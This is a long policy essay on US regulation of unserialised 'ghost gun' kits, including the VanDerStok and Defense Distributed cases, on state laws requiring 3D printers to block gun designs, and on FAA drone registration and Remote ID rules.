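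The Act covers any "weapon" that "may readily be converted" to fire. Gorsuch reasoned that people often call a man-made object by its name before it is finished, as when they call a newly bought flat pack a table. The Act also expressly covers starter guns, the pistols that fire blanks at races, because people can convert them to fire bullets. Some kits took no more time or effort to finish than a starter gun takes to convert, so they qualified too. He applied similar reasoning to partly complete frames, and added that the serial-number requirement would make little sense if it applied only to finished ones.

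Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito each wrote a dissent. Thomas's best argument was that Congress had included weapons that people could readily convert but had not said the same about frames or receivers. If an unfinished frame already counted as a frame, he saw no reason for Congress to add those words for weapons. He also feared the majority's reasoning might mean that owners of ordinary AR-15 rifles had illegal machine-gun receivers, since some people convert those rifles to automatic fire. Gorsuch replied that a different statute governs machine guns and that the government did not read it that way.

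Alito objected to the Court applying such a demanding test for facial challenges when the parties had not argued for it.

Under the ruling, a company could still show that its own, less complete product fell outside the Act. The court did not decide whether the rule violated the Constitution, because the plaintiffs had not raised that question.

### Changes of mind at the Justice Department

President Trump took office two months before the decision and ordered a review of gun regulations in February 2025, but his administration did not withdraw the rule. In *VanDerStok and the Ghosts of Gun Deregulation*, published in The Regulatory Review, Andrew Willinger of Duke University argued that Trump and his advisers supported the rule as a measure against crime. He noted that over 65 percent of Republicans also supported it. In December 2024 a gunman had killed the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare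 in New York, and the man police arrested was carrying a 3D-printed gun.

Events in April 2026 suggest that the administration had not settled the question, though Willinger's explanation seemed reasonable at the time. Early that month the government asked for a 90-day pause in the Texas litigation to write a new rule. By 9 April, according to AmmoLand's *ATF to Keep Biden Era Frames and Receivers Rule in Place* (2026), it had told the plaintiffs' lawyers that there would be no new rule. Days later it reversed itself again. AmmoLand's *DOJ Reverse Course Again on Frames & Receivers Rule, New Rewrite Coming* cited anonymous sources who described pressure from gun-rights groups and inside the administration. The sources expected a narrower rule that would still cover easily finished plastic frames but exempt certain metal products.

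ATF announced a large package of regulatory changes on 29 April. A law firm's summary, *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction* (2026), lists the proposal on old records but no new definition of a frame or receiver. In May, ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* said only that legal review was continuing and that a proposal would follow if the review showed that changes were needed. The department was still defending the existing rule in court that summer.

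### The August 2026 ruling

The case had meanwhile returned to Judge O'Connor. The remaining plaintiffs were the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and Defense Distributed, a Texas company that sells unfinished frames and is best known for its printable gun designs. They now argued that the rule was unconstitutional. On 17 August 2026, in Defense Distributed v. Blanche, O'Connor agreed on two grounds.

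First, O'Connor found the rule too vague. Under the Fifth Amendment, a law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and must not leave enforcement to officials' whims. Josh C explains in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era 'Ghost Gun' Rule Unconstitutional* that the eight factors are not a complete list and that the rule does not say how much weight each one carries. O'Connor wrote that the test came down to "guesswork and intuition". He also objected that, under the rule, an item became a firearm at some unknown point between a block of metal and a finished part.

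This criticism is fair for borderline products, but any rule that covers unfinished goods needs a boundary. A fixed boundary, such as a limit on the hours of work remaining, would give clearer notice, but sellers would design products to fall just outside it, as they did before 2022. Companies can also ask for a classification in advance, although this helps businesses more than hobbyists.

The reasoning could also affect more than this rule, because Congress itself used "readily" in the 1968 Act. Knighton (2026), in *Frame and Receiver Ruling May Have Ramifications Beyond 'Ghost Guns'*, suggests that other gun laws using the word could be challenged on the same grounds. ATF had cited older decisions that applied the word, including one from 1970. Defense Distributed (2025) replied in a brief that the 1970 court had not considered the question now at issue.

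O'Connor's second ground was the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. Since the Supreme Court's Bruen decision in 2022, governments have had to show that any law regulating conduct the amendment covers fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. O'Connor noted that the two sides did not appear to dispute that the amendment covered making a gun. The government pointed to colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. O'Connor rejected the comparison because those laws were meant to prevent accidents, while the 2022 rule was meant to make guns traceable. He wrote that the rule "contradicts the actual historical tradition of personal gunsmithing".

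The history of home gunsmithing is better evidence against a ban on making guns than against a rule on selling kits. The 2022 rule allows people to build guns, and anyone who can pass a background check can still buy the parts. In 2008 the Supreme Court described conditions on the commercial sale of arms as presumptively lawful. Willinger wrote in 2025 that courts had generally not been receptive to the idea that the Second Amendment protects buying parts to assemble a gun oneself. Defenders of the ruling would reply that a right to build a gun means little if the government can restrict the supply of parts.

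The plaintiffs lost three further claims under administrative law. Crump (2026), in *Federal Judge Rules ATF Frame-and-Receiver Rule Unconstitutional in Defense Distributed Case*, reports that O'Connor thought ATF had adequately explained why it changed its definitions, citing new technology and crime data.

O'Connor's injunction protects Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and the foundation's current and future members. It covers only Defense Distributed's unfinished M1911 pistol frames and its G80 build kit, unfinished receiver and grip module. The rule still applies to everyone else, as CAT Outdoors' *The Ghost Gun Rule Survived the Supreme Court* (2026) emphasises. But the exception could grow, because anyone who joins the foundation gains the injunction's protection for those products.

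The government had until mid-October to appeal to the Fifth Circuit. It had not announced a decision by 23 August, and it is unclear whether it later appealed. In September, CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits* (2026) reported that the president had told the Justice Department not to appeal a different gun ruling.

Four days after O'Connor's decision, a lawsuit from the opposite side also failed. California and the gun-control group Giffords had complained that ATF treated a partly complete AR-15 receiver as a firearm only if the seller included tools or jigs, although customers could buy those separately. A trial judge had agreed with them in 2024. According to *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords ‘ghost guns’ challenge* (Stempel, 2026), three appeals judges unanimously dismissed the case because neither plaintiff had shown harm from ATF's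 policy. They did not decide whether the policy was sound.

### State laws

ATF found that at least 17 states and the District of Columbia had laws on privately made firearms. The main difference from the federal rule is that some of these laws also cover guns people already own.

| | New sales and home building | Unmarked guns already owned |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rule | Sellers must mark kits and readily finished frames; home builders need not mark their guns | Only a dealer who takes one in must mark it |
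| California | Home builders must get a serial number from the state before they start | Owners had to have them marked; possessing an unmarked gun has been a crime since 2024 |
| Illinois | Sellers may supply only marked frames and receivers | Owners had 180 days in 2022 to have them marked |
| Maryland | Sellers may supply only marked frames and receivers | Owners had until March 2023 to have them marked |
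| Texas | No state rule | No state rule |

Virginia joined the stricter group in 2026 with a ban that, according to AmmoLand, makes no exception for guns people already own.

These laws apply to unmarked guns that people already own, but they depend on owners coming forward. The state does not know who has these guns, and the owners who worry police most have the least reason to bring theirs in. The laws are more useful after an arrest, when police can charge someone for having an unmarked gun without proving who built it.

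A state also cannot easily stop packages shipped by sellers outside its borders, so a federal rule on sellers helps even the strictest states. State laws provide a backup if the federal rule is struck down, unless courts reject them on the same grounds. In 2024 Nevada's Supreme Court unanimously rejected Polymer80's claim that the state's definition of an unfinished frame, which did not use ATF's eight factors, was too vague.

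### What the trace counts show

Police asked ATF to trace 1,629 suspected privately made firearms in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, almost 17 times as many. Most of these guns have no serial number to follow, so what ATF counts as traces are reports. The table shows ATF's figures alongside the California justice department's count, which Campus Safety's *What Are Ghost Guns and Are They Being Used in School Shootings?* reproduces.

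| Year | Reported to ATF, whole country | Of these, conversion devices | California's own count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | – | 326 |
| 2018 | 2,648 | – | 687 |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 1,572 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 5,490 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 10,877 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 10,098 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 8,340 |

ATF thinks the increase probably reflects both more guns and police officers who had learned to recognise and report them, but it does not say how much each contributed. From 2017 to 2021, California counted 18,952 of these guns, and ATF received reports of 20,875 from the state. The totals are close, which suggests that California police were already reporting most of the guns they found. Better recognition may have raised both counts, but it is unlikely to explain a 33-fold rise in four years by itself.

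Reporting probably explains more of the later growth outside California, where the yearly average rose almost fivefold between 2017–2021 and 2022–2023, compared with two and a half times in California. North Dakota, with fewer than 800,000 people, reported 998 items in 2022 and 2023, more than the District of Columbia. Most were probably conversion devices, since the state reported 980 of those between 2019 and 2023. One large seizure or an unusual reporting practice seems a more likely explanation for the state's total than exceptional local crime.

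ATF also counts conversion devices, which make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically, as privately made firearms, even when they are not fitted to a gun. Without them, the national total fell by about 11 percent, from 24,308 in 2022 to 21,674 in 2023. These figures are approximate because another ATF breakdown, by type of weapon, gives a lower number of devices. Still, they suggest that home-built guns may have declined after 2022 even though the total including the devices stayed flat.

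Local figures are consistent with this. California's count fell by 23 percent between 2021 and 2023. San Diego County's fell from 210 in 2023 to 129 in 2024, according to the Times of San Diego (2025).

The federal rule was not the only cause of the decline. California tightened its own law in June 2022, two months before the federal rule took effect, and violent crime was falling across the country in 2023 and 2024. Cities were also suing Polymer80. A court ordered the company to pay the District of Columbia $4 million in 2022. It agreed to a $5 million settlement with Los Angeles the following year and closed in 2024. Recoveries of its guns fell by 43 percent between 2022 and 2024, according to Everytown, which credits lawsuits as well as regulation.

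Much of the effect may have come from going after one dominant supplier, as it did with ephedrine wholesalers in 1995. People who lacked the skill to make a frame from scratch depended on a kit company. Guns already built remain in circulation after the company closes, so recoveries should fall more slowly than sales.

The published evidence consists mainly of counts like these, with no comparison group. States passed their laws at different times, so researchers could in principle compare them as Dobkin and colleagues compared the limits on cold medicine. Trace reports would be poor data for this, because a state that passes a law may also train its police to report more guns. Shootings would be a better measure, but the effect would be hard to detect. If people who cannot get a kit buy stolen pistols instead, a law could reduce the number of ghost guns without reducing shootings.

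### Objections from gun owners

Gun-rights writers argue that the problem is too small to justify the rule. Weingarten (2025), in *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces*, calculates that privately made firearms made up 3.2 percent of all guns traced from 2017 to 2023 and were linked to 1.5 percent of gun homicides. Everytown's *The Supply Side of Violence* puts their share of traces at 4 percent, so the two sides nearly agree on the figure. Weingarten's figure for 2023 alone is 5.4 percent. The guns were linked to about 1,700 homicide-related offences over the seven years, which is a lot for a product that was rare in 2017.

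A related objection is that most people who build guns at home obey the law. This is probably true, though nobody knows how many builders there are. The same is true of people who buy finished guns, and they have accepted background checks for decades. The burden on a lawful hobbyist looks modest, since CAT Outdoors prices a serial-numbered AR-15 receiver at about $40. The burden is heavier for small companies, which must get a licence, mark their products and keep records, and some may stop selling kits.

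Alan Gottlieb, the founder of the Second Amendment Foundation, goes further, claiming in the foundation's *SAF Win* (2026) that the rule made people criminals merely for owning a piece of plastic. He exaggerates, because the new duties fall mainly on sellers, and private owners need not mark their guns. But a small seller who misjudges the eight factors could be prosecuted. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately in VanDerStok about the state of mind that prosecutors must prove, a requirement that may protect some sellers who make honest mistakes.

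Critics also doubt that serial numbers solve crimes, since a trace leads only to the first buyer, who may have sold the gun years ago. Everytown, citing ATF data, replies that of the 1.7 million crime guns traced from 2019 to 2023, police recovered half within three years of their first retail sale. A recent buyer is more likely to remember what happened to the gun, and several guns traced to one buyer may reveal a trafficker. The background check could also stop some people from buying, even if tracing never solved a case.

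Many gun owners fear that records of serial numbers will become a national register and that the government could use it to confiscate guns. The fear has some basis, because Congress could lift the existing bans on a register and on searching closed dealers' records by name. But it applies to every gun a dealer has sold, so it is more an objection to the 1968 system than to the 2022 rule.

Some determined criminals will get guns despite background checks on kits, but others may not have the contacts to buy an illegal gun or the patience to make a frame from raw material. ATF found that people under 25 made up 33 percent of known possessors of these guns from 2017 to 2021 and 39 percent in 2022 and 2023. Many of them were too young to buy a handgun from a dealer, and a background check on kits removes what was probably their easiest source. It does not stop someone who prints a frame at home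 from a downloaded design, because they don't need to buy an unfinished one.

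## Printed-gun files and printers that refuse to print guns, 2013 to 2026

The 2022 federal rule on gun kits relies on sellers, who must put a serial number on an unfinished frame and run a background check on the buyer. A person with a 3D printer can make a frame instead of buying one. The printer builds objects in thin layers from a digital design, usually in plastic, and printing a frame takes only the printer and the same plastic that people use for toys and plant pots. No licensed business handles the frame, so nobody runs a background check or has to add a serial number.

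Printers have also become common. Bill Decker, chair of the Association of 3D Printing, estimates that the number worldwide has grown from 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million (Lieb, 2026, *First-of-its-kind law in New York*). Some cost only a few hundred dollars. With no seller of frames to regulate, governments could still try to control the design files or the printers, and they began with the files.

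### The federal attempt to control files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, the Texas company that later challenged the kit rule, published files for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. Within days the State Department told the company to take them down because posting them online might amount to exporting weapons data without a licence. It was applying the arms-export rules that had once covered encryption. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and other websites kept copies.

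Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation sued in 2015. The following year the Fifth Circuit refused to let the company resume publication while the case went on, mainly because of the possible harm to national security. But in June 2018 the Trump administration settled, agreeing to let the company publish the files and to pay almost $40,000 towards its costs.

A group of states objected, and on 31 July 2018, the day before the planned release, a federal judge in Seattle blocked the government from carrying out the agreement. By then, the company had already been sharing files online for a few days. In 2020 the government moved most civilian guns from the State Department's export list to the Commerce Department's, but it still required a licence to post ready-to-print gun files openly on the internet. A federal appeals court allowed the change in 2021.

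Because this is an export rule, it does not stop one American from giving a file to another, which some states also wanted to prevent.

### New Jersey's law

New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed in July 2018. In November, the state made it a crime to print a gun or gun part without a manufacturer's licence, and a separate crime to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make one.

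After the attorney general's letter, the company took the files off its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives. It began distributing them online again in 2020, but now screens visitors and refuses anyone outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

New Jersey could influence a company with a known address and something to lose, but not the people who already had copies of the files. Blackman and Flores, who represent the company, report in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that its publications led to millions of downloads.

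The Australian state of New South Wales went further in 2015 and made possessing files for printing a gun a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison. But police will usually find such files only when searching a computer for another reason. Like a law against hacking tools, a ban on files may be more useful for adding a charge after an arrest than for stopping the files from spreading.

### When a file counts as speech

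Defense Distributed and the foundation argued that New Jersey's law violated the First Amendment because all computer code is speech. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected that argument on 12 February 2026. Krause (2026), writing for the court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, accepted that the amendment can cover code but held that judges cannot assume it does. Code that only makes a machine do something falls outside the amendment, just as robbing a bank isn't speech even if it teaches someone how to rob one.

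Judges must look at the facts of each case, including:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether people can read it or only a computer can
- how people use it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what it communicates, if anything

A text file about the Liberator's history is plainly speech, and New Jersey's law does not cover it. A file that goes straight into a printer has a much weaker claim to protection as speech. The difficult cases are design files that engineers can open, study and alter but that a printer cannot use directly. Under this test, an annotated design that engineers share for discussion would probably have a stronger claim than the same design sent to a customer who only wants the object.

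The court did not rule on such files, because the complaint had not explained what each file contained or how people used it. The trial judge had offered the plaintiffs a chance to add those facts, but they declined. The court also held that the law was clear enough to enforce. It dismissed the Second Amendment claim because the plaintiffs had not alleged that anyone had tried to print a gun and been stopped.

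The title of Everytown Law's article, *In groundbreaking decision, Third Circuit finds no constitutional barrier*, overstates the result, because the court never decided whether New Jersey's law would survive if the files did count as speech. The Second Amendment Foundation, on the losing side, says in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) that the dismissal rested largely on technicalities. That is more accurate, but it understates the importance of the new test, which a federal judge in Florida adopted two weeks later.

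After the Third Circuit refused a rehearing, the plaintiffs petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 August 2026, in case No. 26-184. They argue that the ruling conflicts with the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger*, the encryption case. The Sixth Circuit treated source code as speech and considered what the code does only when deciding whether the government had a good enough reason to restrict it. Under the Third Circuit's approach, by contrast, a publisher can lose before the state has to justify its law.

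New Jersey might still win under the other approach. In 2001 another appeals court, the Second Circuit, treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld a law against distributing it, because the law targeted what the program did.

New Jersey at first waived its right to respond to the petition. On 24 September the justices asked for a response, which usually means that at least one of them wants to consider the case more closely. The state filed its brief on 25 November, and the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) showed no decision at the start of December. The petition also asks whether New Jersey's federal court should have returned the case to Texas, where it began, so the Supreme Court could take the case without deciding the question about code.

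### New York's printer law

On 27 May 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a budget package that applies control to the machine. It will require printers to have "blocking technology", which checks each design before printing and refuses those that would produce a gun or certain gun parts. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) sets out how the state will get there:

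1. Within 90 days of the law taking effect, three state bodies convene a working group of experts in fields such as 3D printing, digital security and gun regulation.
2. The group has a year to recommend minimum standards, including how well the detection must work and how to make it hard to bypass.
3. If the group finds that the requirement is not technologically feasible, it reports that and the state need not write any rules until the group changes its mind.
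4. Otherwise, the state's criminal justice division has nine months to publish rules.
5. One year after that, nobody may sell or deliver a printer in New York without the technology.

If every step takes the full time allowed, the sales ban will start in the second half of 2029, about three years after the law takes effect.

The law also covers computer-controlled machines that cut objects from solid material, which many factories use. Under a companion section, the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), the attorney general can go to court to stop unlawful sales, and people harmed by a violation can sue. Gun businesses that break the rule face a $5,000 penalty for each product. A gunsmith with both state and federal licences can buy an unrestricted printer only after the attorney general verifies the licences and authorises the sale in writing.

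New York may also keep a library of gun designs, including scans of guns that police have seized, for companies developing detectors. The library would have to be secure, because a leak would release a large, well-organised collection of the files that other laws are meant to suppress.

### California's wait for a standard

California's AB 2047 was originally much stricter. Under the version the state Assembly passed in May 2026, the California Department of Justice would have written the standards itself and published a list of approved models. Manufacturers would have had to attest that each model complied. According to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*, the bill would also have made it a crime for owners to disable the blocking technology.

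The state Senate rewrote the bill in August. Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) reports that the amendments removed the fixed deadlines, the list of models and a $25,000 penalty. They also removed an exemption for industrial printers, so the bill covered more machines.

The final version became law on 26 September 2026. It depends on ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards for industry. The text in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) works like this:

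1. From July 2027 at the latest, the Department of Justice checks every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology.
2. If it has, and the standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has two years to set minimum performance standards. It can depart from ASTM's version.
3. One year later, it becomes unlawful to sell a printer in California that does not meet them.
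4. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking.

If ASTM publishes a standard just before the first check in July 2027 and officials then use their full two years, the sales ban will begin in mid-2030.

The department may still require manufacturers to certify their models but no longer has to. The law exempts printers used only to make film and theatre props.

The headline of *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) describes existing machines as exempt. This is true for people who keep their printers, because the law restricts only selling a printer or transferring it for something of value. But no clause expressly exempts old machines, so the ban, read literally, would apply to someone selling a used printer unless the department makes an exception.

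In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Kerry Stevenson (2026), who edits the trade publication Fabbaloo, calls the bill "effectively neutered". He argues that reliable detection is impossible, so ASTM will never publish a standard and the law will never have any effect. He suspects that legislators wanted credit for acting on gun crime without responsibility for a rule that could not work. He is speculating about their motives, and "never" is a strong prediction, but he is right that California has let a private body decide whether the law takes effect, without requiring it to decide.

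### How a printer would recognise a gun part

A design file typically describes an object's surface, often as thousands of small triangles. Software converts the design into a list of movements for the printer. A detector could examine either the design or the list of movements, and it could run on the user's computer, in the printer or on a company's server.

One method is to compare shapes. The detector measures features of the design, such as its dimensions, curves and hole positions, and scores their similarity to those of known gun parts in a library. If a score is above a threshold, the printer blocks the job. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compared the idea to a phone app that identifies a flower from a photograph.

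Companies already use shape-search software to find similar parts in their catalogues. Physna, an Ohio company that develops such software and could profit from a mandate, told Lieb that the technology was mature and ready to use.

Policing a printer is harder than finding a similar part for an engineer, though. An engineer wants the match and can ignore bad results, whereas a person printing a gun wants the detector to fail, and a person printing a lamp may have no way to overrule a false match. Lowering the similarity threshold catches more gun parts that differ slightly from those in the library, but it also blocks more harmless objects. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation gives the example of an S-shaped wall hook that resembles a part for converting a gun to automatic fire. Some tubes also look like gun barrels, and an object's intended use may not be clear from the file alone.

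### How many blocked jobs would be innocent

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if gun parts are rare. The following figures are assumptions to illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose a state has 100,000 printers with detectors, and each does 100 jobs a year, for a total of 10 million jobs. If one job in 10,000 is a gun part, 1,000 jobs are gun parts and 9,999,000 are not. A detector that catches 90 percent of gun parts and wrongly blocks 1 percent of everything else will stop 900 gun parts and 99,990 other jobs, so more than 99 percent of the jobs it blocks are not gun parts.

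In general, let g be the share of jobs that are gun parts, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of innocent jobs that it wrongly blocks. The innocent share of all blocked jobs is then:

(1 − g)f / [(1 − g)f + gd]

The table keeps g at one in 10,000 and d at 90 percent, and varies the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate (f) | Gun parts blocked | Innocent jobs blocked | Innocent share of blocked jobs |
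|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 900 | 99,990 | 99.1 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 900 | 9,999 | 91.7 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 900 | 1,000 | 52.6 percent |

Half the blocked jobs would still be innocent with a detector that made only one mistake in 10,000.

Whether this is tolerable depends on what happens after a printer blocks a job. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the average owner would lose one innocent job a year, which is less trouble than jams cause on most printers. But the errors would not be spread evenly. A business that makes pipe fittings might have its main product blocked every time, and it would need a way to appeal. If printers reported blocked jobs to the police, officers would receive 111 false reports for every real one. Neither state's statute requires printers to report blocked jobs, and the number of false reports is a good reason not to add that requirement.

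The 90 percent detection rate is probably generous too. It might hold for well-known, unaltered designs, but people who want to print guns will look for designs that get through or use an older printer. If printers last five years and sales are steady, only about a fifth of the machines in use will have detectors a year after a sales ban begins. Even if the detectors were perfect and nobody tried to avoid them, most gun parts would then be printed on machines without one.

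### Why banknotes are easier

Supporters of printer laws can point to colour copiers as a precedent, since many won't copy banknotes. Notes in many currencies carry a pattern of small circles that copiers can detect. The computer scientist Markus Kuhn named it the EURion constellation in 2002. A group of central banks also supplies detection software, which makers of printers and image programs have adopted voluntarily. Adobe acknowledged in 2004 that it had built such software into Photoshop.

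Banknotes suit this approach because the central bank designs them and can add a mark for machines to detect. There are also a limited number of designs to recognise. A forger who changes the design enough to escape detection makes a shopkeeper more likely to reject the note.

Detecting gun parts differs from detecting currency because nobody can make the people who design printable guns add a mark for detectors. There is also no fixed list of shapes to block, since a gun part has to work but does not have to look like any other gun part. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) made much the same comparison when it opposed New York's plan.

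Detecting banknotes is easier than detecting gun parts, but many counterfeits still get through. According to the US Secret Service, nearly 60 percent of the counterfeit money recovered in the United States in 2013 came from inkjet or laser printers, up from less than 1 percent in 1995. Counterfeiting might have grown more without the detectors, because they probably stop people who would try it on impulse with an office copier. A gun detector might similarly stop a curious teenager from printing a well-known gun design on a new printer.

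### Supporters and opponents

Everytown supports both laws mainly as a way to enforce older ones. It counts eleven states that generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and six more that require serial numbers on them, but police cannot see what people print at home. A printer that blocks gun files would enforce the law without police having to monitor home printing. Everytown's grassroots network, Moms Demand Action, stresses in *California Legislature Passes Groundbreaking Legislation to Stop 3D-Printed Guns* (2026) that California's law applies to future sales and gives manufacturers time to comply.

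EFF argues that the laws would burden honest users but barely affect people determined to print a gun, because they could build a printer from widely available parts. If the check runs on a company's server, the company could see every design its customers print, including unpatented inventions. Established manufacturers could also use the requirement to lock customers into their own software and keep out smaller competitors. EFF expects companies to sell the same version of each printer in every market, so a rule in New York could affect buyers worldwide.

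That last prediction may be the best argument both for and against the laws. If a few large manufacturers supply most home printers, one state's law could change most new machines. In July 2026 a group of American prosecutors wrote to three of the best-known makers, asking them to adopt blocking technology without waiting for a mandate, according to Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026).

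Decker told Lieb that the Association of 3D Printing supports the legislation in both states, but that "it's not going to work" and is mostly a political statement. Stevenson noted in August that the big industrial printer manufacturers had kept quiet, presumably because they thought the California bill would exempt them.

The National Rifle Association defends making guns at home as a tradition older than the Constitution, and says the laws will restrict only people who obey them. The second argument is less convincing against a law that requires printers to block guns by default than against a law that only bans printing them, because the block applies to everyone who buys the printer. But if manufacturers put the same detector in every printer, law-abiding hobbyists would lose the ability to print guns in states where that is still legal.

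### Printed guns in crime

Nobody has a good national count of printed guns in the United States. The federal trace figures combine them with guns from kits. *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation* (2026), which announced Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill, relied on Everytown's analysis of police recoveries in twenty cities. Recoveries are useful evidence that printed guns are reaching criminals, but police have also become better at recognising them.

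In 2026 police found 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose, according to Moms Demand Action. Its list of Californian cases also includes many conversion devices. The devices may be a more serious problem than printed guns in the United States, because people there who want an ordinary pistol illegally can often buy a stolen one. California's law covers both guns and conversion devices.

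Printing matters more where other guns are scarce. In 2014 a Japanese court sentenced a man to two years in prison for making guns with a 3D printer, and British courts have jailed people for it since 2019. In October 2019 a gunman in Halle, Germany, tried to enter a synagogue and then killed two people nearby. He had made his own weapons, some with printed parts, and they jammed repeatedly. Rebels in Myanmar have used printed guns against the army since the 2021 coup.

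These cases show that people can make printed guns despite strict gun laws, but such cases are few compared with shootings in the United States. Countries with strict gun laws also control other things a shooter needs, including ammunition. In Britain and Japan, buying ammunition generally requires a permit, so a person with a working printed gun may have nothing to fire from it. American federal law does not require a background check to buy ammunition.

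California has also started to regulate gun barrels. A 2025 law, described in the California Attorney General's *Regulations*, gives gun businesses new duties before they sell a separate barrel or a machine for making guns. A printer owner may still need to buy a metal barrel, and a shop can check a customer more easily than a printer can detect a gun part by its shape.

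## Consumer drones, 2015 to 2026: registration, Remote ID and identifying the operator

People print guns in private, out of sight of the police. A drone flies in plain view, but its operator may be a mile away, and a guard on the ground cannot read the registration number on its side. American rules have therefore concentrated on the operator and on ways to link that person to the aircraft.

### Why aviation law did not fit

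Ordinary aircraft are expensive, and regulators oversee them at several points. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design, registers the aircraft and licenses the pilot. The pilot is also on board and so has a strong reason to avoid a crash. A small camera drone, by contrast, costs a few hundred dollars, and its owner can fly it within minutes of opening the box and risks only the drone.

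At first, businesses needed individual permission from the FAA to fly drones. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) reports that more than 5,500 operators had received it by August 2016. That month, general rules replaced most of these case-by-case approvals. Anyone who passed a written test could then fly a drone lighter than 55 pounds for business, in daylight and within sight, and the aircraft did not need FAA certification. For small drones, the agency had largely replaced control of producers with rules about operators and flights.

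Many aircraft continually transmit their position to controllers and other pilots. The FAA has banned most drones from using this system because so many of them could crowd the frequencies and hide planes carrying people.

### Registration and the 250-gram threshold

In December 2015 the FAA required owners of drones weighing between 250 grams (0.55 pounds) and 25 kilograms to register. Hobbyists had to give their name and address, pay $5 and put an identification number on every drone they owned. Those who did not register risked a fine or up to three years in prison.

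The lower limit came from a task force that the FAA had convened that autumn, made up mainly of companies and aviation groups. The task force used the formula for kinetic energy, E = ½mv², where m is mass and v is speed. It assumed that an 80-joule blow to the head would kill 30 percent of the time. A 250-gram drone falling at 25 metres a second has about 78 joules of energy (½ × 0.25 × 25²). After allowing for how often drones fail and how crowded the ground is, the task force expected less than one death in 20 million hours of flight.

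This calculation was about people on the ground, but a light drone can also damage an aircraft. In January 2025 a man launched a drone, reportedly a model just under 250 grams, to look at the Los Angeles wildfires. He lost sight of it, and it hit a firefighting plane and made a hole in the wing. He later pleaded guilty to a federal offence.

Manufacturers designed drones to stay under the weight threshold. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, released a 249-gram drone in 2019, and sensors in a 2025 American study detected a later model from the same product line more often than any other. Sellers of unfinished gun frames had also stopped just short of a legal definition, but their customers ended up with guns as dangerous as any other. A lighter drone, by contrast, does less harm when it falls on someone, so the threshold achieved part of its purpose even when companies designed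 around it.

John Taylor, a hobbyist near Washington, challenged the registration rule and won in May 2017. In *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta* (2017), Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the FAA had offered hobbyists only voluntary guidelines since 1981, and that in 2012 Congress had forbidden it to make "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The FAA argued that it was only enforcing an old law that required all aircraft to be registered. Kavanaugh replied that the agency had never applied that law to models and was now imposing new fees, duties and penalties on their owners. He accepted that registration might improve safety but said that changing the statute was up to Congress.

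About 760,000 hobbyists had registered under the rule, according to Kelley Drye's *That Won't Fly*. Congress restored the rule that December in a defence bill, and in 2018 it removed most of the hobbyists' exemption. The FAA had lost because Congress had not authorised the rule, not because registration violated anyone's rights, so a short clause in a statute was enough to fix the problem.

### What a drone broadcasts

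A registration number helps police who have the drone in their hands, perhaps after a crash, but nobody can read it from the ground during a flight. Congress had asked the FAA in 2016 to develop a way to identify drones from a distance. The result, which the agency adopted in January 2021, was Remote ID, a radio signal in which a drone broadcasts its identity, its position and the position of its operator or take-off point. On a new drone it works like this:

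1. Before take-off, the drone tests its transmitter. If the transmitter does not work, the drone must not be able to take off.
2. From take-off until shutdown, it broadcasts at least once a second over a short-range link such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The message contains an identification number, the time, the drone's position, altitude and speed, the position and altitude of the controller, and any emergency.
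3. Anyone in range with a suitable phone and app can read the message.
4. The public cannot look up the owner's name. Only the FAA, and officials to whom it gives access, can match the number to the registry.

The controller's reported position has to be accurate to within 100 feet, close enough for a police officer to walk up to the person holding it.

Older drones do not have Remote ID equipment. Their owners can attach a small transmitter, called a module, or fly without one in an area that the FAA has approved. Clubs, schools and universities can apply to have an area approved, and each approval lasts four years.

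| Way to comply | What people nearby learn about the operator | Where the drone may fly |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in Remote ID | The controller's current position | Wherever the other flight rules allow |
| Add-on module | The take-off point | Only within the operator's sight |
| No equipment | Nothing | Only within sight and inside an approved area |

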